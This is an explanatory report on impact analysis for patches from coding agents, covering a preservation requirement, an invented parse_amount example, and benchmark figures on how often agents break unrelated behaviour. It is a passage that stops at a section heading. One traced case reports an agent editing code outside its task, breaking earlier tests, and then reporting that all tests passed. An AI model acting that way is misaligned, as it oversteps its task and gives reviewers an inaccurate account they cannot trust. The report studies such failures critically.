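# Impact analysis before admitting an AI-proposed software change: checking that unrelated behaviour is preserved

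## What must an impact analysis establish before a change is admitted?

Change impact analysis deals with the consequences of altering a program. Because the parts of a program rely on one another, an edit in one place can alter what happens in another, sometimes far away. Jönsson and Lindvall, in the textbook chapter *Impact Analysis*, trace the literature to a 1972 paper. They also give reasons not to judge an edit by its size. Some of the world's most expensive programming errors, as of 1983, each came from changing one digit in a correct program. Practitioners on an industrial project in the late 1990s estimated only a third of the changes they would have to make.

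Many edits now come from coding agents, which are language models that read a code base, edit it and run commands to carry out a request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a developer handing over a request and receiving a finished change. The edits make up a patch, which on many projects arrives in a pull request, the formal proposal to merge it. Someone must then decide whether to admit the patch. The base version is the program before the patch is merged. For much of what the program does, the base version is also the only complete record of how it ought to behave.

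Developers guard against damage mainly with tests, short programs that run a piece of the software on a chosen input and check the result against an expected one. A regression is behaviour that worked in the base version, that nobody meant to change, and that no longer works. A regression test is one that developers rerun after a change to see whether earlier behaviour still holds. Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark for coding agents from the histories of real projects, and they grade each submission with two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the base version and must pass once the agent has carried out the request. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the base version and must still pass afterwards. A test that passed before the submission and fails after it counts as a regression. This measure is practical, but it misses regressions in behaviour that no test covers.

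Doing what was requested and preserving existing behaviour are separate achievements. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to revise failed patches, shows a patch that passed all 644 scored regression tests but failed both tests of the requested behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes the reverse in an experiment that gave a repair system the benchmark's own test for the bug. Some of the resulting patches passed that test but failed regression suites that the experimenters had held back.

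### Two definitions of impact analysis

The usual starting point is Bohner and Arnold's 1996 collection *Software Change Impact Analysis*. As Jönsson and Lindvall report it, impact analysis means working out in advance what a change could lead to, side effects and ripple effects included, or estimating which parts somebody will have to modify to make it. Pfleeger and Atlee's 2006 textbook defines it as "the evaluation of the many risks associated with the change". Their definition also covers estimating what the change would do to the schedule and how much work and other resources it would take. Pfleeger had used nearly the same words in 1991, and Arnold and Bohner's *Impact Analysis – Towards a Framework for Comparison* (1993) quoted them while noting that the field had no agreed definition.

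Bohner and Arnold's analysis produces a list of the parts that must change and the parts that may be affected, while Pfleeger and Atlee's produces a judgement about how bad those consequences could be and what they would cost. The list has to come first when deciding whether to admit a change, because nobody can weigh a risk they have not identified. But the list alone doesn't show how serious the effects would be. A patch might reach twelve functions without harming any of them, or reach only one function that is critical, such as one that runs the payroll.

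Bohner and Arnold (1993) assume that analysis comes before the edit, remarking that normally nothing changes during an impact analysis except people's understanding of what the change would involve. With a coding agent, the patch usually exists before any impact analysis. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) divides the work into finding the parts to modify and finding the other parts that the modification may affect. The agent has already chosen which parts to modify, so a reviewer who asks only what else those edits affect accepts that choice without examining it.

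The impact set of a change is the set of parts it affects. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018), following Bohner, distinguishes the candidate impact set, which an analysis predicts, from the actual impact set. Precision is the share of predicted parts that the change actually affects, so low precision wastes a reviewer's time. Recall is the share of affected parts that the analysis predicted, so low recall lets faults through. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean.

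Arnold and Bohner define the actual set as the parts that somebody modified in carrying out the change, while Jönsson and Lindvall define it as the parts that the change affected. Jönsson and Lindvall's definition is more useful for deciding whether to admit a change, because a patch can affect parts that nobody modified. Reviewers are least likely to look at those parts, since they do not appear in the patch. Arnold and Bohner add that the actual set is normally not unique, because the same change can be implemented in several ways. An impact analysis therefore describes one patch, and a different patch for the same request needs its own analysis.

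### An invented example: parse_amount

In this invented example, an online shop's program has a function (a named piece of code that other parts of the program can call) named parse_amount. It turns text into a number, so "12.50" becomes 12.5. On blank text it raises an error, which interrupts the program unless the calling code handles it. Two parts of the program call parse_amount. The checkout uses it to read the discount box. The bank-file import uses it to read the amount in each row of a file of incoming payments, and relies on the error to reject any row that has no amount.

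Customers who leave the discount box blank at checkout cannot complete their order, so a developer asks a coding agent to treat a blank box as zero. The agent edits parse_amount so that it returns 0 for blank text. Checkout now works, but the import, which also uses parse_amount, records a payment of zero for every row without an amount. Every test passes because none covers a blank row.

| Situation | Base version | Agent's edit | Narrower edit | Change wanted? |
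|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout, discount box blank | Error | Discount of 0 | Discount of 0 | Yes |
| Checkout, discount "5.00" | Discount of 5 | Discount of 5 | Discount of 5 | No |
| Bank file, row with "120.00" | Payment of 120 | Payment of 120 | Payment of 120 | No |
| Bank file, row without an amount | Row rejected | Payment of 0 recorded | Row rejected | No |

The narrower edit leaves parse_amount alone and checks for a blank box inside the checkout code, which fulfils the request just as well without affecting the import. The broader edit's fault is an ordinary one. Stengg and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing how a function sorts its results breaks callers that relied on the old order.

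### The preservation requirement

Write P for the base program, P′ for the changed program, and D for the set of inputs on which somebody wants different behaviour. The patch preserves unrelated behaviour if

P′(x) = P(x) for every x outside D.

Inside D, P′(x) must instead be what the request asked for. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, make the same distinction for bug fixes. They split a program's inputs into those on which the bug shows and those on which the program already behaves correctly. They call it incomplete fixing when a patch leaves the behaviour wrong on some of the buggy inputs, and regression introduction when it breaks the behaviour on inputs that were handled correctly. Here D is the set of buggy inputs. When a programmer tidies code without wanting any new behaviour, D is empty and the formula covers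 every input.

Checking is easier outside D than inside it, because the base version gives the right answer for any input outside D. Its answers inside D are wrong, so testers need some other way to decide what is correct, which they call an oracle. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that automatically generated tests helped against newly introduced regressions but helped very little with incomplete fixes.

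Whether the analysis finds the fault depends on how P and x are defined. Suppose that P is only the function parse_amount and x is the text it receives. The request then appears to call for a change on blank text, so D contains only blank text, the agent's patch meets the requirement, and the analysis misses the fault. The analysis finds it if P is the whole program and x is a whole situation, such as a customer submitting the checkout form or a clerk loading a bank file. D then contains checkouts with a blank discount box, but not bank files with a missing amount. For such a file, P rejects the row and P′ records a payment, so the patch changes behaviour outside D. Because parse_amount receives the same blank text in both cases, an edit to that function alone cannot serve both callers.

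The input also includes the state the program starts from. *Expressing and Checking Intended Changes via Software Change Contracts* (Yi, Qi and colleagues, 2013) compares two versions of a piece of Java code only when both start from matching states, meaning that the variables the versions share, and the data those variables refer to, must agree. Loading the same bank file into yesterday's database and into today's therefore counts as two different inputs.

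### Why D is rarely written down

A request states D in passing at best. The developer names the case that is causing trouble and leaves the rest implied. *And nothing else* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) showed that formal specifications have the same gap. The standard style of specification had no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else", which made specifications lengthy, cumbersome and hard to revise. Computer scientists call this the frame problem, after an older puzzle in artificial intelligence. Someone writing in plain English can easily add "and nothing else", but may have no idea what the words cover.

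Some of the rules a change must preserve exist only in people's heads. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that an agent's patch can follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the available tests, yet still violate a business rule that nobody has written into the code base. One such rule might be that a bank row without an amount is not a payment.

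Yi and colleagues tried to write D down directly. Their change contract accompanies the patch and states when behaviour should change and what the new version must then do. Its preserves_when clause states where the old behaviour must remain. One of their examples adds a case-sensitivity setting to a file search. The search must ignore case when the setting is off and behave exactly as before when it is on. Under the contract, any difference between the two versions' results where the condition for change does not hold points to a regression bug. Without a contract, they note, it is difficult to tell such a bug from progress.

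The skill does not seem to be rare. After a single tutorial, sixteen final-year students scored 92% on questions about reading, applying and writing such contracts. But the questions covered only small programs and fragments, and the writing questions came with a description of the desired change, which a one-line request to an agent usually lacks.

The contract for parse_amount would fit in two sentences. When a customer submits the checkout form with the discount box blank, the order goes through with a discount of zero. All other behaviour stays the same, including the rejection of bank rows without an amount. Only someone who knows that the import calls parse_amount would think to mention the bank rows, so in practice the reviewer works out D and the candidate impact set together, using each to correct the other.

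### What counts as behaviour

The equality P′(x) = P(x) should cover errors and stored data as well as returned values. On blank text, the base version of parse_amount raises an error, so there is no returned value to compare with the new version's 0. Yi and colleagues give errors their own clauses in a contract, separate from those for normal endings. Stored data matters because the import might print the same closing message in both versions while only one version adds a row of zero to the ledger.

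Behaviour also includes side effects, which programmers define as anything code does besides returning a value, such as sending an email or charging a card. (The impact-analysis literature uses the same phrase for unintended damage from a change.) Timing can matter too, because an import that produces an identical ledger in five hours instead of five minutes may miss the bank's deadline.

However, requiring exact equality in all these respects would rule out every patch. No two runs take exactly the same time, and a log entry that includes the time of day differs between runs even when the code is identical. Whoever performs the analysis has to specify which differences count and how much variation is acceptable. The contracts of Yi and colleagues are a careful notation, but they cover only sequential programs and cannot express requirements about how values change during a run.

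### What the reviewer needs in hand

Before admitting a patch, the reviewer needs a statement of the intended change that is precise enough to distinguish the sound patch from the faulty one. "Treat a blank discount box at checkout as zero" is precise enough, but "treat blanks as zero" describes both patches equally well. The reviewer also needs an account of the behaviours the patch could affect, including those whose code it doesn't change. For parse_amount, a search for every place that calls the function would find the import, though larger programs need more elaborate methods.

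The analysis should give evidence that the change preserves each of those behaviours it was not intended to alter. A passing test is evidence for the behaviour it exercises and little else. In the example, the tests might well cover discounts of five and payments of 120, but they do not cover rows without an amount.

The remaining item is a list of what nobody checked. The preservation requirement covers every input outside D, but a test run tries only a finite number of them, so the list will not be empty for any program of realistic size. People leave this item out most easily because "all tests pass" sounds complete. In the example, the list would have been more useful than the test results, because a reviewer who reads "bank-file rows without an amount: not tested" can run one such row through both versions and see the import record a payment that never took place.

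## How often do coding agents break behaviour they were not asked to change?

It is hard to say how often agents make mistakes like the parse_amount example, in which a correct fix at the checkout breaks the bank-file import, because researchers count them in different units. In one large experiment from 2026, agents worked through sequences of twenty requests and broke at least one passing test in 23% to 43% of the sequences, depending on the model. The rate per request was about 2.5%, which is the figure a reviewer needs when judging a single change.

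### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built the BOBA-BENCH benchmark from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They cut these histories into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers made together with new tests. A language model wrote the text of each request from those tests rather than from the developers' code, and the agent never sees the tests.

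The agent receives one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. It can run the program and any tests it finds or writes, and it decides when to submit its work. A grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. The agent does not see the results, and the next request follows even if tests fail. Before releasing a chain of requests, Cuadron and Gupta confirmed that the developers' own patches pass every hidden test at every step, so every request can be completed without breaking an earlier test.

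Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. The first column of figures below comes from the first attempts, and the other two are averages over all eight.

| Model | Requests completed | Chains passing every test at the end | Chains in which a passing test broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 28.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
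| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% |

On average, the agents ended 51% of chains with every test passing, but they got through only 39% without missing a request or breaking a test along the way. The last column includes chains in which the agent later repaired the damage. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, only 27% ever passed again. A model's completion score is also a poor guide to how much it breaks. GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 complete almost the same share of chains, but Fable 5 breaks a passing test in ten more chains per hundred.

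### What the agents broke

The agent mostly broke tests of its own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta examined the first failure in each chain, because every earlier request had passed and the agent inherited no damage. The agent broke existing behaviour in 731 of these failures. In 624 of the 731, it broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back, and in 103 it broke only tests from the original project.

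The agent could see and run the project's original tests but not the hidden tests for earlier requests, and it had no memory of carrying out those requests. The split may therefore mean that visible tests protect the behaviour they cover, or only that later requests tend to concern recently written code. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, an agent might well break less on a project where every merged change includes its own tests. BOBA-BENCH mostly measures what happens to behaviour that the agent has no tests for, such as the bank-file import in the invented example.

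Two traced cases show how an agent can break behaviour it was not asked to change. In one, GPT-5.6-sol was asked to make three features of a command-line library work together. It had added those features itself in the latest commit, while working on the previous request. When it checked the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, it saw that the features dated only from that commit and concluded that there was none. It then redesigned the features, and two of them stopped working when used alone.

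In the other case, Claude Fable 5 had to add a method for writing out lists. It ran the project's tests and found two failures in a neighbouring method that writes out dictionaries. Those two tests were out of date because they still expected a colon that an earlier request had told the agent to leave out. The agent noted that the failures were already there and were outside its task. It put the colon back anyway, which broke two hidden tests from earlier requests, and reported that all 87 tests passed. Cuadron and Gupta chose both cases for clarity, not at random, so the cases show how this kind of breakage can happen but not how common it is.

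### Are regressions the commonest failure?

Cuadron and Gupta sorted all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts by cause. Among first failures, regression is the most common cause for all ten models, accounting for 37% to 55% of each model's total. Among all new failures, including those later in a chain, it is the most common cause for nine of the ten models and accounts for 31% overall. The first failures are the better guide for a reviewer whose base version is sound.

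The failure labels are not very reliable. One model, GPT-5.6-sol, picked one of 17 tags for each failure, a second model reran the doubtful cases, and no human relabelled any of them. On an earlier sample, two models chose the same tag only 55% of the time. An existing test broke in 44% of first failures, a more reliable figure because it comes from test results and needs no judge.

Whether regressions are the most common type of first failure depends on how the failures are sorted. In 56% of first failures, only the new request's own tests failed. The labels split these among missed requirements, wrong logic and several other causes, but together they outnumbered regressions. The more useful figure for deciding whether to admit a change is the 38.5% of first failures in which the agent passed every test of the new request and broke only earlier behaviour. A reviewer who checked only the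 requested behaviour would have admitted these changes.

Test results can be wrong in both directions. The second judge confirmed that 795 of the 4,787 failures occurred because a hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. But Cuadron and Gupta expect the true share of regressions to be higher, because damage to untested behaviour isn't counted.

### Agents compared with human developers

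BOBA-BENCH cannot show whether people do any better, because it includes only chains in which the developers' patches pass everything. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people, using pull requests from public Python projects. It covers 4,798 pull requests from agents and 1,026 from people, all for kinds of task that affect program structure.

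The researchers looked for breaking changes, meaning edits that stop existing users of a piece of code from using it as before. Renaming a function is one example, because code that calls it by the old name will fail. Without running the program, their tool reconstructs each edited fragment as it stood before and after the edit, converts both versions into syntax trees (structured outlines of the code), and compares the trees against 17 patterns of removal, modification and addition. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the 3,538 detections by hand; one confirmed 90 and the other 88. The tool therefore raises few false alarms by its own standard, but the check does not show how many breaking changes it misses.

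The tool flagged breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of humans', where a patch is one commit's edits to a single file. For whole pull requests, it flagged 11.3% of agents' and 21.18% of humans'. Part of the difference between pull requests may come from their size. The analysis included about 36 patches per human pull request and about five per agent pull request, so a human pull request had far more chances to contain at least one breaking change.

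The title comes from splitting the patches by type of task.

| Type of task | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents broke existing behaviour less often than people when building features or fixing bugs, but more often when refactoring or doing upkeep. The refactoring figure matters most for preservation, because refactoring is meant to leave behaviour unchanged and any break is therefore a fault. The split between building and maintenance is less clear than the paper's title suggests, since agents also did worse on performance work, which Ferdous and colleagues class as building. The study also compares different pull requests for agents and people, so it cannot rule out that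 people give agents unusual chores.

The 3.45% figure and BOBA-BENCH's 23% to 43% could both be right, because they count different units and detect different things. The first is a share of single-file edits, and the second is a share of twenty-request chains. The agent's edit to parse_amount changes only what the function returns for blank text, not its name or parameters, so none of the tool's renaming or removal patterns would flag it, but a test of a bank row without an amount would. Conversely, the tool flags the removal of an unused function, although no test would fail. It also cannot distinguish deliberate removals from accidental ones, so the human figure of 7.40% may consist largely of changes that the developers intended.

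### Larger tasks and longer loops

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger tasks, using 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of related commits that together deliver one piece of functionality, and on average it touches 27 files. An agent works through a project's milestones, building on its own earlier changes, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on.

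For each milestone they count the tests the agent fixed and the tests it broke. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed. Precision, which here has nothing to do with impact sets, is

(fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1),

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. The best precision among 15 combinations of model and agent software was 37.8%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and the worst was 12.7%. These figures sound catastrophic, but the formula weighs breakage heavily. An average milestone comes with 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes all 17 and breaks 34 of the others has a precision of 18/52, or 35%, although it has preserved more than 99% of the tests it could have broken. Whether those 34 failures are trivial or disastrous depends on what the tests guard.

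When Deng and colleagues gave agents each milestone separately, on the developers' code, scores exceeded 80%. When agents worked on their own accumulating code, the best score was 38%. In that setting, agents kept implementing new functions at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues attribute this to regressions accumulating faster than the agents repaired them. They also had a model classify the original faults in Claude Opus 4.6's runs. Logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing in the wrong way, accounted for about 57% of the recorded failure events. Unnecessary edits were a separate category, so most of the failures in these runs did not come from the agent making changes outside its task.

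*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and works towards a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code to meet them. Most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a passing test, and only two, both Claude Opus models, finished more than half that way.

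Two features of the design raise these numbers. The instructions forbid both agents to run any tests, whereas the agents in BOBA-BENCH ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Weaker models also tend to use all 20 rounds while stronger ones finish early, so weaker models, which are already more likely to break something, get more chances to do so. Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds, but only for 12 of the 20 models. Their results may soon be out of date, since each provider's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones. Results from other papers may also cover different tasks. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses the published release, which has 226 tasks.

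### Do agents' edits make later work harder?

An undetected regression might also make the code harder to change later. Failures late in a long sequence of changes don't establish this on their own, because the later requests may just be more difficult. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two causes by running the same task from two starting points. They built 100 episodes of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent started once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own earlier work, with the same request and the same hidden tests. Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

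Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers'. When the tests of earlier changes also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points, with 33.6% success on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own. Nearly all of that gap came from the two-thirds of starting points that already failed earlier tests. On those, agents ended with every test passing only 1.9% of the time, and they solved the new task 7.6 points less often. Where the agent's earlier code passed all earlier tests and had not already completed the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar result, with agents about one point worse on their own verified code than on the developers'. An agent's code is therefore a sound base for further work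 if someone has checked that it passes the earlier tests.

The 14-point gap is not a regression rate, because many of the inherited failures belong to requests that the agent never completed. In 28% of cases, it had produced no valid change at all.

The runs that began from the developers' code provide a more direct figure, though Pan and colleagues do not single it out. Every earlier test passes at the start of those runs, so if one fails at the end, the agent's latest change broke it. Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, agents solved the new task in about 46% of cases, but did so with all earlier tests still passing in only 34%. In roughly 12% of cases, or about a quarter of the apparent successes, the agent therefore did what was asked but broke something that an earlier change had established.

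### What the rates depend on

| Study | What counts as a break | Unit | Rate for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdous and colleagues | Code matches a breaking pattern | One file in one commit | 3.45% |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Code matches a breaking pattern | Pull request | 11.3% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | A passing test fails | One request | About 2.5% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | A passing test fails | Chain of 20 requests | 22.9% to 42.8% |
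| Pan and colleagues | New task solved, earlier test fails | One request, from developers' code | About 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | A passing test fails | Task of up to 20 rounds | Over 75% for most models |

Cuadron and Gupta's per-chain regression rate is higher than their per-request rate mostly because each chain contains many requests. Their graders recorded a regression at 1,403 of 55,545 requests, or 2.5%. If that risk were independent for each request, 40% of twenty-request chains would contain at least one regression. The actual share in the first attempts was 35%, slightly lower because some chains had several regressions. The high per-chain rate can therefore be explained without assuming that agents suddenly get much worse late in a chain.

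Within BOBA-BENCH, the regression rate varies by nearly a factor of two between models, and it also depends on the software around the model. On a subset of 58 chains, GLM-5.3-Flash broke a passing test in 26% of chains with a minimal set of tools and in 36% to 62% with three richer sets. Adding a round of repair after each failure raised the regression rate by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model.

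The effect of differences between tasks is harder to isolate. In BOBA-BENCH, agents passed all the new tests but broke an old one on 2.1% of requests, which is the closest measure to Pan and colleagues' 12%. The sixfold difference could come from the models, since the two studies have none in common, or from the requests. Pan and colleagues' instructions have a median length of 24 words, while those in BOBA-BENCH average about 600. A short request leaves more of the intended change unstated, but nobody has yet varied request length while holding everything else constant.

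Someone deciding on a single pull request can start from the per-request figures of 2% to 12% and adjust for the type of task, going outside that range if necessary. But both figures count only breaks that a test caught, so neither would include the parse_amount fault.

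## How is it worked out which behaviours a change could affect?

Tests don't reveal regressions in behaviour they don't cover, so whoever checks a patch must first work out which behaviours it could affect. The evidence can come from the code, recordings of the program running, the project's past changes, or a comparison of the code's meaning before and after the edit. Each source yields a candidate impact set that is prone to different kinds of error.

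### Following calls backwards

The simplest method uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. A tool builds the map by reading the source code without running it, which is called static analysis. Starting from the edited function, the tool lists every function that calls it, then every function that calls one of those, and so on until it finds no new ones. It traces calls backwards because a caller relies on what the called function returns.

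Suppose the shop's program now also has a refund form and a nightly report. The form uses parse_amount to read the sum a customer is claiming, but it discards blank entries before calling the function. The report counts the day's rows in the database's payments table, where the bank-file import stores payments. The tool works backwards from parse_amount and lists the checkout, the import and the refund form.

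| Part | Predicted? | Affected by the agent's edit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Yes | Yes | A blank discount box now counts as zero |
| Bank-file import | Yes | Yes | It records payments of zero |
| Refund form | Yes | No | It never passes blank text to parse_amount |
| Nightly report | No | Yes | It counts the payments of zero |

The candidate set C and the actual set A have three members each and share two, so

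precision = |C ∩ A| / |C| = 2/3

recall = |C ∩ A| / |A| = 2/3.

F1 is also 2/3. Recall slightly overstates how well the method finds accidental effects, because the developer asked for one of the three effects, the change at the checkout. The tool finds only one of the two accidental effects.

In a large program, an unlimited walk can return a large share of the code, since most functions have callers that have callers of their own, so tools stop early. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) tested a version that follows calls for only a short distance and adds the other methods of the same class. (A class is a bundle of related code and data, and a method is a function that belongs to one.) The test used 100 bug fixes from Java projects, and the correct answers were the other methods that developers had edited in the same commit. This version found 64.7% of those methods, but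 only 7.6% of its predictions were right, so a reviewer would read about thirteen methods for each relevant one.

The map is also incomplete when a program chooses its functions while running. With reflection, a program can look up a function by a name stored as text. If the import read the name "parse_amount" from a configuration file and used it to find the function, the source code would contain no call for the tool to detect. The static step in katIA, a tool by Stengg and colleagues, ignores reflection, outside libraries and any link that passes through an intermediate function.

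Chianti, an early tool for Java, compares two versions of a program, splits the difference into small "atomic" changes and lists the tests whose execution those changes may have altered (Ren, Shah and colleagues, 2004, *Chianti*). For each listed test, it also identifies the changes that may have affected it, so a developer whose test fails after a long editing session can ignore the others. Ren and colleagues ran Chianti on a year of changes to Daikon, a program-analysis tool, and on average it listed 52% of Daikon's unit tests, which check small pieces of code.

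A list of that kind rules out about half the tests, which helps when choosing what to run, but a listed test may give the same result before and after the change. In the parse_amount example, the list would include any test that loads a bank row of 120.00, because that test runs the edited function, even though it passes on both versions. Seeing the test on the list could still prompt a reviewer to ask what other rows the import receives.

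### Following values and conditions

Program slicing traces an edit through individual statements. It starts from the variables on the edited lines and follows data and control dependencies. A statement has a data dependency on another if it uses a value that the other set, and a control dependency if the other determines whether it runs.

The bank-file import does three things with each row:

1. It calls parse_amount on the text of the amount.
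2. If parse_amount raises an error, it rejects the row.
3. Otherwise, it saves the result to the payments table.

The third step depends on parse_amount in both ways. The value it saves comes from the function, and it runs only if the function raises no error. When a row has no amount, the agent's edit causes the third step, which previously didn't run, to run and save a zero. The call graph only identifies the import as a place to look, while a slice leads to the line that saves the zero.

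The refund form stays on the list, however, because its total depends on the number that parse_amount returns, and the slice records only that a value could change. The nightly report stays off the list because it is linked to the import through a database table, with no variable connecting them.

Hanam, Mesbah and Holmes, in *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis*, tested whether slices help reviewers trace an edit through unfamiliar code and found no statistically significant benefit. Eight graduate students and three professional developers reviewed changes to three JavaScript files, looking for planted bugs or for calls to functions whose behaviour had changed. Some reviews used a plain diff, which shows old and new lines side by side, and others used a diff with slices added. Each combination of file and tool had only two to five reviews, so the experiment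 could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Comparing what the code means

Hanam and colleagues blamed the disappointing result on noise from two sources. One is the line-by-line comparison that ordinary slicing tools start from, which flags a line even if only its layout has changed. In one of their examples, a programmer moves an opening bracket onto a new line, and the tool wrongly marks the function's return value as possibly changed. Comparing syntax trees avoids this because the trees don't include layout.

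Slices are also noisy because they mix different kinds of effect. Hanam and colleagues' tool, SemCIA, separates four kinds: functions that run because of a new or altered call, statements that run under an altered condition, variables that receive a new value, and variables with a new name. To trace new values, it marks each value as changed or unchanged and carries the marks forward. If an edit changes y from 0 to 1 but leaves x unchanged, SemCIA marks a later copy of x as unchanged but marks the product of x and y as changed.

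The SemCIA evaluation covered about 2,000 commits from three projects. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of false alarms that the syntax trees removed. The abstract gives 9–37%, the introduction gives 29–53%, and the counts in the results work out at 23–49%, depending on the kind of effect. According to the abstract, separating the effects also made the impact sets 19–91% smaller. Part of that reduction comes from sorting the effects into four lists, and a reviewer who wants every effect still has to read all four.

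The eleven participants also did some reviews with SemCIA, during the same period as their reviews with the plain diff and ordinary slices. They were significantly faster with SemCIA than with the other tools on three of the four tasks. For example, they spent 76–84% less time looking for calls with the wrong arguments. In the longest file, which had six such calls, they found 29% with the plain diff, 42% with ordinary slices and all of them with SemCIA. SemCIA did not clearly help with faulty conditions, which were already easy to spot in the plain diff. Some participants complained that it hid the surrounding code.

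SemCIA would not solve the parse_amount problem, because it analyses one file at a time and the import could well be in a different file from parse_amount. It also merges all the runs of a statement into one. If a function returns 5 for one caller and 10 for another, SemCIA records that the result is 5 or 10, but not which caller gets which value. The edit to parse_amount changes the result only for blank text, which the refund form never passes. An analysis that kept the callers separate could use this to rule the form out, but one that merged them would still raise the false alarm.

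*Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2016) defines impact as a difference in behaviour between the old and new versions of a program. Under that definition, a successful refactoring has no impact, so reviewers and testers can skip it.

### Recording the program as it runs

Recording a run of the program shows which links it actually used. A tool adds logging instructions to the program, runs it, usually through its tests, and logs each call and exchange of data. The tool then follows the logged links outward from the edited function. It also logs calls to functions that the program looks up by name, so reflection doesn't hide those links.

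Tavakoli and Alimadadi (2026), in *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript*, built such a recorder for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. In JavaScript, one function often sets off another without calling it. In their example, a function triggers an event, and another part of the program has set a second function to run whenever that event occurs. The second function sets a timer, and when the timer runs out, a third function runs and calls two more. In the source code, no chain of calls leads from the first function to the last two, but the recorder logs every step. It also logs when one function reads a variable that another has written.

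The log records only what ran. If no test loads a bank file, the log contains no link between the import and parse_amount, so the import is missing from the prediction. If a test loads a file in which every row has an amount, the log contains the link but doesn't show what happens on a row without an amount. Tavakoli and Alimadadi single out timers, event handlers and delayed responses as easy to miss, because they may run only under particular conditions.

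### Looking at what changed together before

A project's history can reveal links that appear in neither the code nor a recording. If developers have often edited two functions in the same commit, an edit to one is a reason to look at the other. Tavakoli and Alimadadi measure such a pattern by its support, the number of past commits that changed every function in it, and by its confidence:

confidence = support of the whole pattern / support of the edited functions in it.

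Suppose eight past commits changed parse_amount and six of them also changed the nightly report, perhaps because both had to follow new rounding rules. The pattern has a support of 6 and a confidence of 6/8, or 75%. The commit history therefore gives a reason to check the report, which call-graph analysis missed.

Commit history is noisy evidence, though. Tavakoli and Alimadadi discarded commits that touched more than 30 files, since these are mostly housekeeping, and still found false patterns. Some came from tangled commits, which mix unrelated edits, and others from links that had since disappeared. Shared commits also don't show which part depends on the other. The nightly report depends on the import, not the other way round, but an analysis based on their history would flag each whenever somebody edited the other.

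Yadavally and Nguyen give an example from Apache Ivy, a tool that manages the libraries a Java program needs. A bug fix changed three files that had changed together in eight earlier commits. Only one of those commits changed just those three files, and the others changed as many as 282. New code has the opposite problem, because a function that an agent added last week has almost no history.

Tavakoli and Alimadadi compared history with recordings using 50 past commits from ten Node.js projects. Two people, one from outside the research team, listed the functions that deserved inspection after each commit. The table shows the share of each method's top suggestions that were on that list.

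| Suggestions inspected | History | Recordings | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 49% | 71% | 58% |
| Top 20 | 42% | 51% | 47% |
| Top 60 | 41% | 32% | 35% |

Recordings do better when a reviewer has time for only a few functions, and history does better over a long list. The combined ranking comes second every time, so on average it does not improve precision. The better reason to use both is that they find different functions. Of the relevant functions among the top 60 suggestions, 22% were found by both methods, 36% only by recordings, and 42% only by history, so a reviewer who used only recordings would have missed that 42%.

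### Links outside the code

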